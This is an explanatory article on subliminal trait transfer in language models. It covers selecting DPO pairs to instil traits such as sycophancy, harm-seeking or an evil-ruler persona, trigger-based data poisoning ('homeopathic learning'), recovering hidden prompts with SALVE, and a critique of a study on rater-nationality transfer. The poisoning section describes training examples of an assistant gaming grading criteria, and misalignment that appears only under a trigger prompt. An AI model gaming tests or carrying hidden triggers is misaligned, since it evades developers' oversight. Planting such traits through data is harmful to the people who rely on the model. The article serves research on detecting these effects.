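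According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, the method then divides each score by the length of the response and discards negative scores. Without the division, long responses would tend to get the most extreme scores, because small differences can add up over more tokens. If both responses in the example have 45 tokens, the pair's final score is 0.02. The experimenters keep the top fraction of pairs, remove any that directly relate to the trait, and use DPO to train the student on the rest without the trait prompt.

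The score works well with DPO because it has the same form as $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, the difference that DPO training increases. If the selector is also the student's starting model, $\Delta$ is the value this difference would take for a student that behaved exactly as if it had the trait prompt. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that student's loss on the houseplant pair would be 0.649, compared with 0.693 at the start of training. The student can therefore reduce its loss on the selected pairs by moving towards the prompted behaviour, although there may be other ways.

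*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) presents a theorem that assumes the log-linear model of output probabilities, a selector close to the student's starting model, and some further mild conditions. Under these assumptions, if a student nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs, the changes in its preferences across the whole original dataset correlate with those the trait prompt would have caused. The theorem guarantees a fixed amount of correlation, which could be small. It concerns preferences between the responses in the dataset, so it does not guarantee that the student will name owls as its favourite animal. It also does not cover students from other model families.

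Selection could also work on ordinary examples with one response each, using only the difference the prompt makes to that response, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect this to be less effective. Supervised datasets are often less varied, and all the examples in a dataset push towards the behaviour its makers wanted to teach. The differences between two responses to the same question point in more directions, so the selector has more to choose from.

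### What students learn from selected pairs

The main experiments used Tulu 2.5, a large preference dataset for training helpful assistants, with OLMo2-7B-Instruct as the selector. For each trait, the researchers kept the top tenth of the pairs. Shetty describes three kinds of test:

| Trait prompt | Pairs removed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Love an animal and bring it up in everything | Those that mention the animal | How often answers to ten general questions mention it |
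| Respond only in a particular language | Those not entirely in English | How often answers to ten general questions are in that language |
| Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Those directly related to the prompt | How many answers a language model judges to be misaligned |

All three kinds of trait transferred. When asked to explain budgeting, a student trained on pairs selected for elephants compared personal finances to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. A student trained on pairs selected for the evil ruler said that, as the ruler of a kingdom, it would punish dissent harshly and rewrite public narratives. The elephant example is more convincing because budgeting has nothing to do with animals, while a question about a ruler facing challenges partly prompts a tyrannical answer.

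Aden-Ali and colleagues report that animal preferences and misalignment transfer to other architectures, and the Stanford slides show this transfer. For the language test, the slides show only results in which OLMo2-7B-Instruct was both selector and student.

Hu and colleagues later used the method with a smaller selector, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and two harmful traits. From 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, they selected 25,000 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 25,000 for a wish to harm humans. They trained five students on each set: the selector itself, a larger and newer OLMo, a Llama, a Qwen and Rnj-1-Instruct. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait compared with both the original model and a control trained on random pairs from the same dataset. The control matters because ordinary preference training might also make a model more agreeable.

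It is less clear how well hidden the signal is. A filter that removes every mention of elephants leaves playful metaphors in place, and a prompt about sycophancy probably selects for pairs in which the chosen answer is slightly warmer. Someone who compared thousands of selected pairs with random ones might notice a difference in tone, whereas a human reader has much less to notice in number sequences.

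### Why readable text crosses between models

Selected pairs transfer between model families more easily than number sequences do, probably because the meaning of text varies less from model to model than associations between numbers and animals do. Any model that has learned English has learned that flattery goes with eagerness to please, so a pair in which the warmer answer was chosen should shift most student models in a similar direction. A link between owls and the number 087 depends on chance details of one model's training.

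Shetty and colleagues assume that all models share roughly the same $\psi$ vectors. This assumption fits number sequences poorly but seems to hold much better for meaningful text.

Other experiments with readable text support this. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about subjects including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin to models from other families. Hu and colleagues cite Andrew Draganov and colleagues, who found that transfer between models is possible when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of meanings.

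However, comparing the pairs with the numbers is not entirely fair. The number lists came straight from a teacher, while the preference pairs were the strongest tenth or less of a large collection. Selected pairs may transfer to other models partly because they carry a stronger signal. The training methods also differ, and in Lawrence Feng's experiments, transfer from selected pairs increased with LoRA rank.

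### How much selection strengthens the signal

The earlier illustration, in which each example gives a weak push averaging 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1, also applies to selected data. Six hundred unselected examples, about as many as each national cohort provided in the study of human raters, give an expected total push of 12, about half the standard deviation of that total.

Now suppose that someone scores 12,000 pairs and keeps the top 5 per cent, which is again 600. If the pushes follow a normal distribution and the score measures them perfectly, the average push of a selected pair is

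$$0.02 + \frac{\varphi(1.645)}{0.05} \approx 0.02 + 2.06 = 2.08$$

Here the top 5 per cent begins 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and $\varphi(1.645)$, about 0.103, is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The total push is now about 1,250, roughly a hundred times as large as before. Reaching the same total without selection would take more than 60,000 pairs.

The real gain is likely to be much smaller, mainly because no score measures the push perfectly. If the correlation between score and push is $\rho$, the average push of a selected pair falls to about $0.02 + 2.06\rho$. Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 for individual number lists. At those values, selection would multiply the average push by about 6 to 29. Preference pairs may have higher or lower correlations, and $\rho$ should usually be lower when the selector and student come from different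 families.

The filter reduces the gain further because it removes pairs that mention the trait, and some of these are likely to be among the highest-scoring. Selected pairs also resemble each other, and DPO gives less weight to a pair once the student strongly prefers the chosen response. After the student has learned from a few warm answers, many similar ones therefore add little. The total push also doesn't measure behaviour, because a model can't name owls in more than 100 per cent of its answers.

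The factor of a hundred also depends on the invented average of 0.02. If the 12,000 pairs instead had an average push of −0.02, slightly away from owls, an unselected sample would tend to make the student like owls less. The top 5 per cent would still have an average push of 2.04 towards owls. Selection can therefore produce a preference for owls from a dataset that would otherwise weaken it.

### Recovering the trait from selected pairs

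If the selected pairs all favour one trait prompt, it should be possible to infer the prompt from the pairs. Hu and colleagues do this with SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which needs no prior knowledge of the trait.

SALVE first replaces the system prompt with a list of trainable vectors, known as a soft prompt. It adjusts these vectors to fit the dataset while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vectors do not correspond to words, so SALVE then prompts the same model to write out its system prompt. The model sometimes gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, measures how well each candidate fits a batch of 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

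SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. With these as system prompts, Qwen named the teacher's animal 88 per cent of the time. Seven other prompt-search methods never found a prompt that named the animal. LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model describe a soft prompt, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so that description step seems to matter more than SALVE's particular search.

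For the pairs selected for sycophancy or harm, Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times with each student. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed five ways training on the data might change behaviour, and another model checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every student, at least one run produced a prompt that made the trait easy to guess. Random pairs from Tulu 2.5 almost always produced generic prompts with scores near zero.

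The recovered prompts often named the trait. One from OLMo-2-1B included an instruction to imagine being a malevolent AI whose only purpose was to make others suffer. The prompts also contained invented details. One about sycophancy from OLMo-3-7B included unrelated text about carbohydrates, and one from Qwen switched to Chinese.

These results suggest that models from several families can detect the same trait in the selected pairs, which helps explain why the pairs affect them all. But Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden trait. A single prompt probably captures only a dataset's strongest effects, so the near-zero scores on random pairs do not rule out a weaker signal.

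### Selecting from random numbers

Selection can also create a preference when no teacher model generated the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal using numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999.

They used 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled in every reply with random numbers. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all of them. Then they estimated how training on each number would affect the student's choice of animal. For the token at position $t$, the estimate is

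$$I_t = \nabla \ell_t^\top q$$

where $\nabla\ell_t$ is the gradient of the student's loss on that token. The vector $q$ is the gradient of the loss for answering "elephant" to 50 questions about favourite animals, scaled to length 1, minus the average of the same quantity for 16 other animals. When $I_t$ is positive, a small training step on the number makes "elephant" more likely relative to the other animals.

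Long and Paulo trained the original model again on the same lists but masked some of the numbers, which means the numbers stayed in the text but the student got no training signal for predicting them. The original model named elephants in 17 per cent of its answers. Masking the 27 per cent of numbers that worked most strongly against elephants raised this to 80 per cent. Masking numbers at random gave 18 to 21 per cent, and masking the numbers that most favoured elephants reduced the figure almost to zero.

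The effect was spread across many numbers. Masking 10 per cent of them raised the elephant rate to 50 per cent, and masking half raised it to 92 per cent. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by estimated effect and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the rate rose steadily from 1 to 50 per cent across the ten groups. This suggests that the effect came from many small associations, whereas the divergence-token account of teacher-written numbers attributes most of the influence to a few rare positions.

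The effect was weaker for other animals. With 27 per cent of the numbers masked, the rate rose from 2 to 54 per cent for cats and from 4 to 45 per cent for wolves, but it reached only about 6 to 8 per cent for snakes, dragons and orangutans, and barely changed for polar bears.

The numbers were random, so they could not reveal any source's preference, and the whole signal came from Long and Paulo's choices about what to mask. The result therefore falls outside subliminal learning, which requires a teacher. It shows that selection can work even when the original data contains no preference.

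Selecting numbers also required detailed knowledge of the student. When Long and Paulo estimated each number's effect using the original model instead of the student they had trained on random numbers, masking the numbers estimated to reduce the preference for elephants raised the rate only to about 25 to 28 per cent. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those whose training differed only in random seed or data order. This fits the idea that associations with numbers are mostly accidents of a particular model, even when selection makes the signal strong. Long and Paulo call their study preliminary and say they don't know why the method works.

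### Giving the teacher a stronger bias

An experimenter can also strengthen a signal in the teacher. In *Subliminal Steering*, George Morgulis and John Hewitt (2026) found that teachers with a system prompt passed on their preference in only one of four models. They then used a steering vector to encode the bias more strongly in the teacher. Hu and colleagues report that this vector is detectable in the data even when the student does not acquire the trait.

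Strengthening the signal can therefore fix a failure to transfer, and so can making the signal easier for the student to learn. Hu and colleagues tried the second approach with prompted teachers. They added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing, on the theory that these would give the model more places to store something like an instruction. In a separate test, they trained only the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. Each change increased transfer, including in two Llama-3 models that had shown almost none with the usual method.

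In these experiments, the teacher is told to think about cats all the time, which probably gives it a much stronger preference than most accidental sources have. Even that preference often fails to transfer under standard training, so a weaker, accidental one should fail at least as often under the same conditions.

### Why adding clean data can strengthen a trait

Transfer also depends on what else is in the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that mixing a teacher's examples with clean ones can strengthen transfer. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience that claims diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

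In the main experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher had instructions to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that began with the user's name, Michael. The name was the trigger, a feature that identified these "poisoned" examples. A student trained only on the poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the questions mentioned Michael.

Clarke and colleagues then added lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists in the training data, the student gave German answers to 72 per cent of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

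The extra training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the German rate to at most 4 per cent. Clarke and colleagues also held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was zero when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned, and returned to zero when all were poisoned.

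They found the same pattern in several other settings:

| Trait and model | Trigger | Rate without clean data (%) | Rate with clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | 0 | 72.0 |
| Answering in German, Gemma-3-4b | The name Michael | 0 | 98.7 |
| Speaking like someone from the 19th century, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Giving misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | A system prompt about passing a test | 6.7 | 15.7 |
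| Misreading digits as 7, small image classifier | A white patch in the corner | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The 19th-century persona came from 600 examples, each answered with an American bird name from an 1838 book that has since fallen out of use. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. Because the names came from the book and not from a teacher model, the experiment did not depend on a shared base model.

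The misalignment experiment is the most relevant to safety, although its effect was the smallest. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated criteria for success in minor tasks. Each came with an "inoculation prompt" that gave passing the grading script as the model's only goal. Developers use such prompts so that the model will associate bad behaviour with an explicit instruction and won't show it when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

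Each dataset had 970 examples, so the mixture with 20 per cent poisoned data contained 194 poisoned examples. Under the inoculation prompt, the model trained on this mixture gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as the model trained on fully poisoned data. Under the ordinary prompt, its rate of misaligned answers stayed close to the original model's, which suggests that inoculation still worked there. A developer who tested the model only under the ordinary prompt would have missed the misalignment under the inoculation prompt.

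Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line while penalising large coefficients. In the poisoned lists, the task of writing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them goes with German. Ridge regression gives more weight to the task, so the student would be unlikely to use German for a different task. The clean lists contain the task but no trace of German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

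A simplified version with two features shows how this works. Suppose that the predicted strength of the trait is

$$k\,a\,t + b\,m$$

where $t$ is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and $m$ is 1 if it mentions Michael, and each is otherwise 0. The constant $k$ is greater than 1 because the task is a more prominent feature of the prompt than the name. The regression chooses $a$ and $b$ to predict 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones, with a penalty of $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$. An ordinary question that mentions Michael has $t=0$ and $m=1$, so its predicted trait is $b$. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the solution is

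$$b = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\lambda}{n_p} + \dfrac{k^2\lambda}{\lambda + k^2 n_c}}$$

With $k=3$, $\lambda=100$, 500 poisoned examples and no clean data, $b$ is about 0.10. It rises to 0.48 with 100 clean examples and 0.83 with 10,000. Increasing the poisoned examples to 10,000 without adding clean data leaves $b$ at 0.10, because extra copies of the same combination do not help separate the name from the task.

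The formula matches several of the results. When $n_p$ is very small, the term $\lambda/n_p$ keeps $b$ low however much clean data there is. Clarke and colleagues found that the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. They also found that it disappears if the poisoned prompts do not mention Michael, since the regression then has no name to assign the trait to. Clean data worked best when it closely matched the poisoned data in task and format. Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect alone and weakened it when added to the mixture.

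Other results fit the regression less well. The formula keeps $b$ low without clean data, but Gemma-3-4b reached 74 per cent German in one run with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. The two-feature version also does not explain why, in ordinary subliminal learning with no trigger, a preference for cats spreads from number lists to questions about animals. To explain this, the regression would need features common to all prompts, which could acquire part of the trait.

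Most real training sets are mixtures, so a similar process could occur with accidental signals. For example, if one group of contributors writes in a recognisable dialect, a model could learn to link the group's opinions to that dialect by contrast with other contributors' answers to the same questions. The opinions would then appear only when a user wrote in that dialect, and a test with standard questions would miss them. Clarke and colleagues chose their traits and triggers deliberately, so their results make this worth testing but don't show that it happens.

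### What an accidental signal would need

Targeted selection works if examples differ in how they affect the student model. For almost any trait, a large, varied dataset will contain some examples that push the student towards it, and an experimenter can keep those and discard the rest. Accidental transfer requires the dataset to push towards the trait on average, because nobody removes the examples that push the other way.

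The examples in a dataset can vary widely without leaning in one direction on average. Long and Paulo could move the elephant rate far up or down by masking some of their random numbers, but training on all of them left the rate about where it started. The random pairs from Tulu 2.5 are similar, since SALVE found no sign of sycophancy or malice in them.

Neither dataset came from a single source with a strong preference, so these null results do not rule out accidental transfer. When the source is a model, accidental transfer is quite plausible. The usual number-sequence experiments keep nearly every correctly formatted reply without selecting for the preference. A company that unknowingly used a teacher with the same preference would get the same kind of data and should expect the same result.

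Transfer from human raters is harder to predict. A cohort's choices would have to favour the trait on average across unrelated questions, and the success of logit-linear selection does not show that they do. Researchers could check this easily with the selection score. They would write a prompt describing the cohort's supposed trait, score all of the cohort's pairs, and compare the average with that of another cohort that judged the same responses. With 600 pairs and a standard deviation of 1, the average for one cohort would have a standard error of about 0.04, so a lean of 0.02 would be too small to detect.

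## Do the traits of human raters transfer through neutral feedback?

So far, nobody has shown that human raters' traits transfer through neutral feedback. The most direct test, a small student study at Stanford, trained models on everyday choices by raters from four countries and found no reliable sign that the models took on those countries' opinions. But it had very little data, and its main measure would have given similar figures if the training had done nothing.

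The idea is still plausible, because people's politics can show in how they write about other things. Priyank Shethia and a co-author, who ran the Stanford study, cite research suggesting that conservatives use more nouns and that non-political social media posts can reveal a person's ideology. Similar habits may affect which answers raters like, but raters only pick between texts that models wrote, so any trace of their politics would be much fainter in their choices than in their own writing.

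### Four countries, 600 choices each

Shethia and a co-author posted *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, a preliminary report, on an online forum. Their data came from PRISM, a collection of human feedback that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn.

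Participants held some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects, and some "unguided" ones about anything they liked. The Stanford team used only the unguided ones and collected about 600 preference pairs for each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. In each pair, the highest-rated answer was the chosen response and the lowest-rated was the rejected one.

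They then used DPO with a rank-16 LoRA to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, each on one country's pairs. Three passes over 600 pairs in batches of 16 took only about 110 training steps.

To measure opinions, the team used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). The questions come from two international surveys, so the dataset also records how people in each country answered. One asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The Stanford team scored the similarity between model $i$ and country $j$ as

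$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q_j|}\sum_{q\in Q_j}\big[1-\text{JSD}(P_i(q),P_j(q))\big]$$

Here $Q_j$ is the set of questions with data for country $j$, $P_i(q)$ is the model's distribution over the answer options, and $P_j(q)$ is the country's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Some questions were not asked in every country, so the American and British scores use about 1,000 questions each, and the Chilean and Mexican scores use only 200 to 500.

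### Small differences in style

The team first looked for differences in writing style. They gave 30 neutral prompts to the American and British models, collected 290 answers and measured 22 features, such as word length and punctuation. Three features differed reliably by the team's test. The American model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were small, at 0.17 to 0.27 standard deviations.

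Even these differences may be due to chance. The team judged each feature by whether its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. With 22 features and no real differences, about one interval would exclude zero on average. If the features were independent, three or more intervals would do so about one time in ten. Related features, such as word count and character count, make clusters of false positives more likely. Answers to the same prompt also resemble each other, so the 290 answers contain less information than 290 independent ones would.

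The team's overall measure of style has a similar problem. They sorted each feature into 50 bins, computed the divergence between the two models, and averaged the results to get 0.1474. But two batches of answers from the same model would also fill the bins a little differently. With $K$ evenly filled bins and $n$ answers per batch, the expected divergence from chance alone is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{4n} = \frac{49}{4\times 145} \approx 0.08$$

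with natural logarithms, or 0.12 with base-2 logarithms. Real features fill the bins less evenly, which lowers the figure, but chance could still account for much of the reported divergence. Shuffling the labels "American" and "British" among the answers and recomputing it would have shown how much.

The team also trained a classifier to tell from the 22 features which model wrote an answer. It was right 52.67 per cent of the time, plus or minus 9.57 points, with results ranging from 45.83 to 60.83 per cent across five splits of the data. They call this a statistically significant improvement over chance, but it isn't one. With 290 answers, the standard error of a classifier that guesses at random is

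$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{290}} \approx 2.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

so 52.67 per cent is less than one standard error above 50. The American model also wrote 150 of the 290 answers, so always guessing "American" would be right 51.7 per cent of the time.

The team also found that the two models' activity at layer 18, averaged over each model's answers, differed along a direction that correlated with the number of question marks (−0.54). However, each model was processing its own answers. If the British model's answers happened to contain more question marks, such a direction would appear even between models with the same weights.

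Even a more convincing difference in style would not show that the raters' nationality caused it. Any fine-tuning can shift a model's answers, as *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns, and the team trained only one model per country. A model could also pick up a style from patterns visible in the training pairs, for example by learning to ask more questions because raters chose answers with questions. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants gave higher scores to longer answers, numbered lists and answers that ended with a question. In a later experiment, *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on people's preferences made first replies 71 characters longer on average and strengthened other traits that people rewarded.

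### Why the opinion scores mislead

For opinions, the team calculated each model's "own-country advantage", which is its similarity to its own raters' country minus its average similarity to the other three:

$$A_i = s_{ii} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}$$

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

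All four confidence intervals include zero, so the team rightly reports no reliable effect. For the same reason, the table isn't good evidence that training worked for the American and British models but failed for the others.

A simpler explanation for the signs is that every model fits some countries better than others. All four models scored about 0.74 on American and British opinions and only 0.70 to 0.72 on Chilean and Mexican ones. Suppose an untrained copy scores 0.74 for the United States, 0.74 for the United Kingdom, 0.72 for Mexico and 0.70 for Chile. Its own-country advantage, which is its score for the country it is labelled with minus its average for the other three, is 0.74 − 0.72 = +0.02 if we label it "American" and 0.70 − 0.733 = −0.033 if we label it "Chilean". The measure can therefore give positive and negative figures without any training effect.

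Comparing different models on the same country avoids this problem. Take an invented case with two countries, where every model starts at 0.74 on American opinions and 0.71 on Chilean ones, and training on a country's raters adds 0.01 to the similarity with that country:

| Model | American opinions | Chilean opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on American raters | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Trained on Chilean raters | 0.74 | 0.72 |

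The own-country measure compares each model's scores on the two countries' opinions (along the rows), which gives +0.04 for the American model and −0.02 for the Chilean one. The true effect is the difference between the two models on the same country's opinions (down the columns), where each model beats the other by 0.01 on its own country's opinions.

The columns can mislead too if one model is worse at everything. Suppose the Chilean model loses 0.02 on both countries, perhaps because of an unlucky training run. The American model then leads by 0.03 on American opinions, and the Chilean model trails by 0.01 on Chilean ones. The average is again 0.01, because the weakness adds 0.02 to the American model's lead on American opinions and takes 0.02 from the Chilean model's lead on Chilean ones.

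The same reasoning can extract an estimate from the published figures. Assume that each similarity score is the sum of a model's general quality $m_i$, a country's ease of fit $c_j$, and a bonus $t$ when the model's raters came from that country. The quality term cancels within each model's advantage, which leaves

$$A_i = t + c_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i}c_j$$

When we add the advantages of all four models, the country terms also cancel, leaving $4t$. The reported advantages add up to −0.006, so the average bonus $t$ is about −0.0015. On this reading, models matched their own raters' countries very slightly less well than chance would predict. The estimate has no margin of error, and because it is an average, it could hide a small positive effect in one country.

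The team also compared models on the same country. The British model matched Chilean opinions better than the Chilean model did, by 0.0024 (p < 0.001), whereas transfer would give the Chilean model the advantage. The low p-value is evidence that the difference between these two particular models holds across questions, but not that it would appear again if the team retrained both with different random seeds. The British model did better generally, and the team acknowledges that random initialisation or data quality may explain this.

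The team reports no repeated training runs, no scores for the untrained model and no correction for multiple tests. Comparing every pair of four models on four countries takes 24 tests, and about one of them would have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The lack of scores for the untrained model is the most serious gap, because without them we don't know whether any of the models' opinions changed.

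### Why every model looked more American and British

Durmus and colleagues had earlier found a similar tilt in a much larger Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This may be because models learn from English text that mostly reflects these countries' views.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a less interesting explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested 43 models and found that the order and labelling of the options strongly affected the answers. All the models favoured the option labelled "A", especially those with a few billion weights or fewer. When they averaged over different orders of the options, pretrained models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question.

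A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree with any population that is evenly divided. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits one country 50–50 and another 90–10. A model that gives each answer half the probability scores the maximum of 1 for the first country and about 0.85 for the second (with base-2 logarithms), even though it has no opinion on the question. In the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a country's answers were spread, the more closely models seemed to match it.

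This matters for the Stanford study because Qwen2.5-0.5B is well within the range where the bias towards "A" is strongest. The team measured opinions from the probabilities of the answer options and does not mention shuffling the options. The scores may therefore depend more on the model's bias towards certain letters than on its opinions about immigration. If fine-tuning slightly changed that bias, the scores for all four countries could rise or fall together, which might also explain why one model did better than the rest for every country.

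### The team's explanations for the null result

The team suggests that there may have been too little data, which is very likely. Lawrence Feng found no transfer through DPO with about 26,000 pairs of number lists, more than 40 times what each country provided here, even though a teacher model was prompted to supply the signal. Ordinary conversation might carry a preference more efficiently than numbers do, but raters are probably a weaker source than a prompted teacher. The team also says that Chile and Mexico had smaller training samples, which contradicts its statement that it balanced the datasets at about 600 pairs per country, unless the balance was very rough.

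A less convincing suggestion is that Qwen already had strong opinions that the feedback could not overcome. All four models started from the same base model, so comparing them on the same country cancels out whatever opinions it had. Strong existing opinions would hide transfer only if they made the answers harder to change. In a model this small, a habit of choosing "A" is a more likely obstacle than firm views on world affairs. A larger base model would probably give a fairer test, although base models differ so much in how readily they acquire preferences that a null result in one is weak evidence about others.

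The team also thinks that the national signal in neutral conversations may be too weak, and the evidence supports this. Preferences have transferred through feedback when a single biased model made the choices or when someone selected the pairs for a trait. Neither was true of the Stanford pairs, which were rated by people with many different views.

Finally, the team asks whether GlobalOpinionQA is sensitive enough. The test can register a difference of 0.0024 between two models. It is less clear whether the score measures opinions at all in such a small model, or whether national averages are the right target. Kirk and colleagues matched their American and British samples to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but in other countries they recruited English-speaking online workers, who may not think like the average Chilean or Mexican. A model could therefore acquire its raters' views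 without moving closer to the survey results for their country.

### How much does the feedback reveal about a group?

PRISM was not designed to isolate the effect of nationality. Participants chose their own subjects and received answers from randomly selected models, so the American and Chilean pairs differ in their questions and answers as well as in the raters' tastes. Kirk and colleagues also caution that the type of conversation is an imperfect guide to how subjective it is. Unguided conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture, but participants were free to bring up politics. Any political conversations could have contributed to transfer, so they do not explain why the Stanford team found none.

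Some of the choices were probably close to arbitrary. The team required a gap of at least 2 points between the chosen and rejected answers, on a scale of 1 to 100 whose numbers the participants could not see. Kirk and colleagues treated scores within 5 points as ties when they ranked the models. Most gaps between the highest- and lowest-rated answers were presumably larger, but pairs near the 2-point minimum would mainly add noise.

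Six hundred pairs also come from far fewer than 600 people. Each participant was asked for two unguided conversations, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns, which gives about seven pairs per person. At that rate, about 90 people would supply a whole country's data. If the team used only the opening turns, the number would be about 300. Choices by one person resemble each other, so they carry less information about the group than choices by different people do. The standard correction for $k$ choices per person, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, is

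$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If each rater makes seven choices, and we assume for illustration a correlation of 0.1 between a rater's choices, 600 pairs carry only as much information as 375 independent ones. Small groups of raters can also give noisy results. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the draws disagreed so much that the ten best models had no clear order.

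Preferences seem to differ between regions. In PRISM, one of Google's models ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among African participants. But these rankings include all types of conversation, and some of the differences must be noise.

A rater's demographic group is usually a weak predictor of how that person will judge a text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, first from the text alone and then with the person's age, gender, race and education added. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, these attributes improved the predictions, but using an identification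 number instead improved them much more.

The attributes added almost nothing for people the model had not encountered. Orlikowski and colleagues found out why by comparing people who had a unique combination of attributes with people who shared a common one. Predictions improved substantially only for people with a unique combination. If just one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the description works like a name, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about the group.

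Individual raters, by contrast, can be identified reliably from enough of their work. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who each judged whether one sentence followed from another and wrote a short explanation. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences, a classifier identified the person from a single judgment 57.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Averaging 50 judgments by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4 per cent, because the subject changes from one item to the next while the person's habits stay the same.

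Averaging over a cohort also cancels out the habits of individual raters. Only what the raters share is left, and the results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that this is often very little. A model trained on thousands of choices by one rater might therefore be more likely to pick up a hidden trait than a model trained on the same number of choices by many raters from one country. The comparison with Chen and colleagues overstates the chance of transfer, though, because a written explanation reveals far more about a person than a choice between two answers.

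These findings don't settle the question for nationality, because all the raters Orlikowski and colleagues studied were in the United States, and people from different countries may differ more than Americans of different ages or races do. Even if individuals' ratings can't be predicted, their group's average could still lean slightly, and enough data could reveal that lean.

Researchers who use a prompted model to look for such a lean should choose the prompt carefully. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models rated texts while taking on the profile of a particular group. For politeness, only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the real group's difference from the overall average. Telling a model to judge like a Chilean may therefore reveal little about Chilean raters. Describing a specific opinion in the prompt, such as support for stricter immigration rules,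 should be safer.

### Larger studies of rater groups

In the closest larger experiment, different groups judged the same material. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses from a shared pool of 1,761. The researchers then trained seven models by DPO on one group's ratings at a time. The smallest model had 1 billion weights, about twice as many as the Stanford model, and the largest had 14 billion.

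| Groups compared | Quality rated | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women's models 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Liberals' models 0.049 higher |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | White raters' models 0.046 higher |

All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models, so the choice of raters can change a model. But the feedback was not neutral, because the prompts concerned gender, many came from collections designed to provoke harmful answers, and the raters explicitly judged the qualities that later changed in the models.

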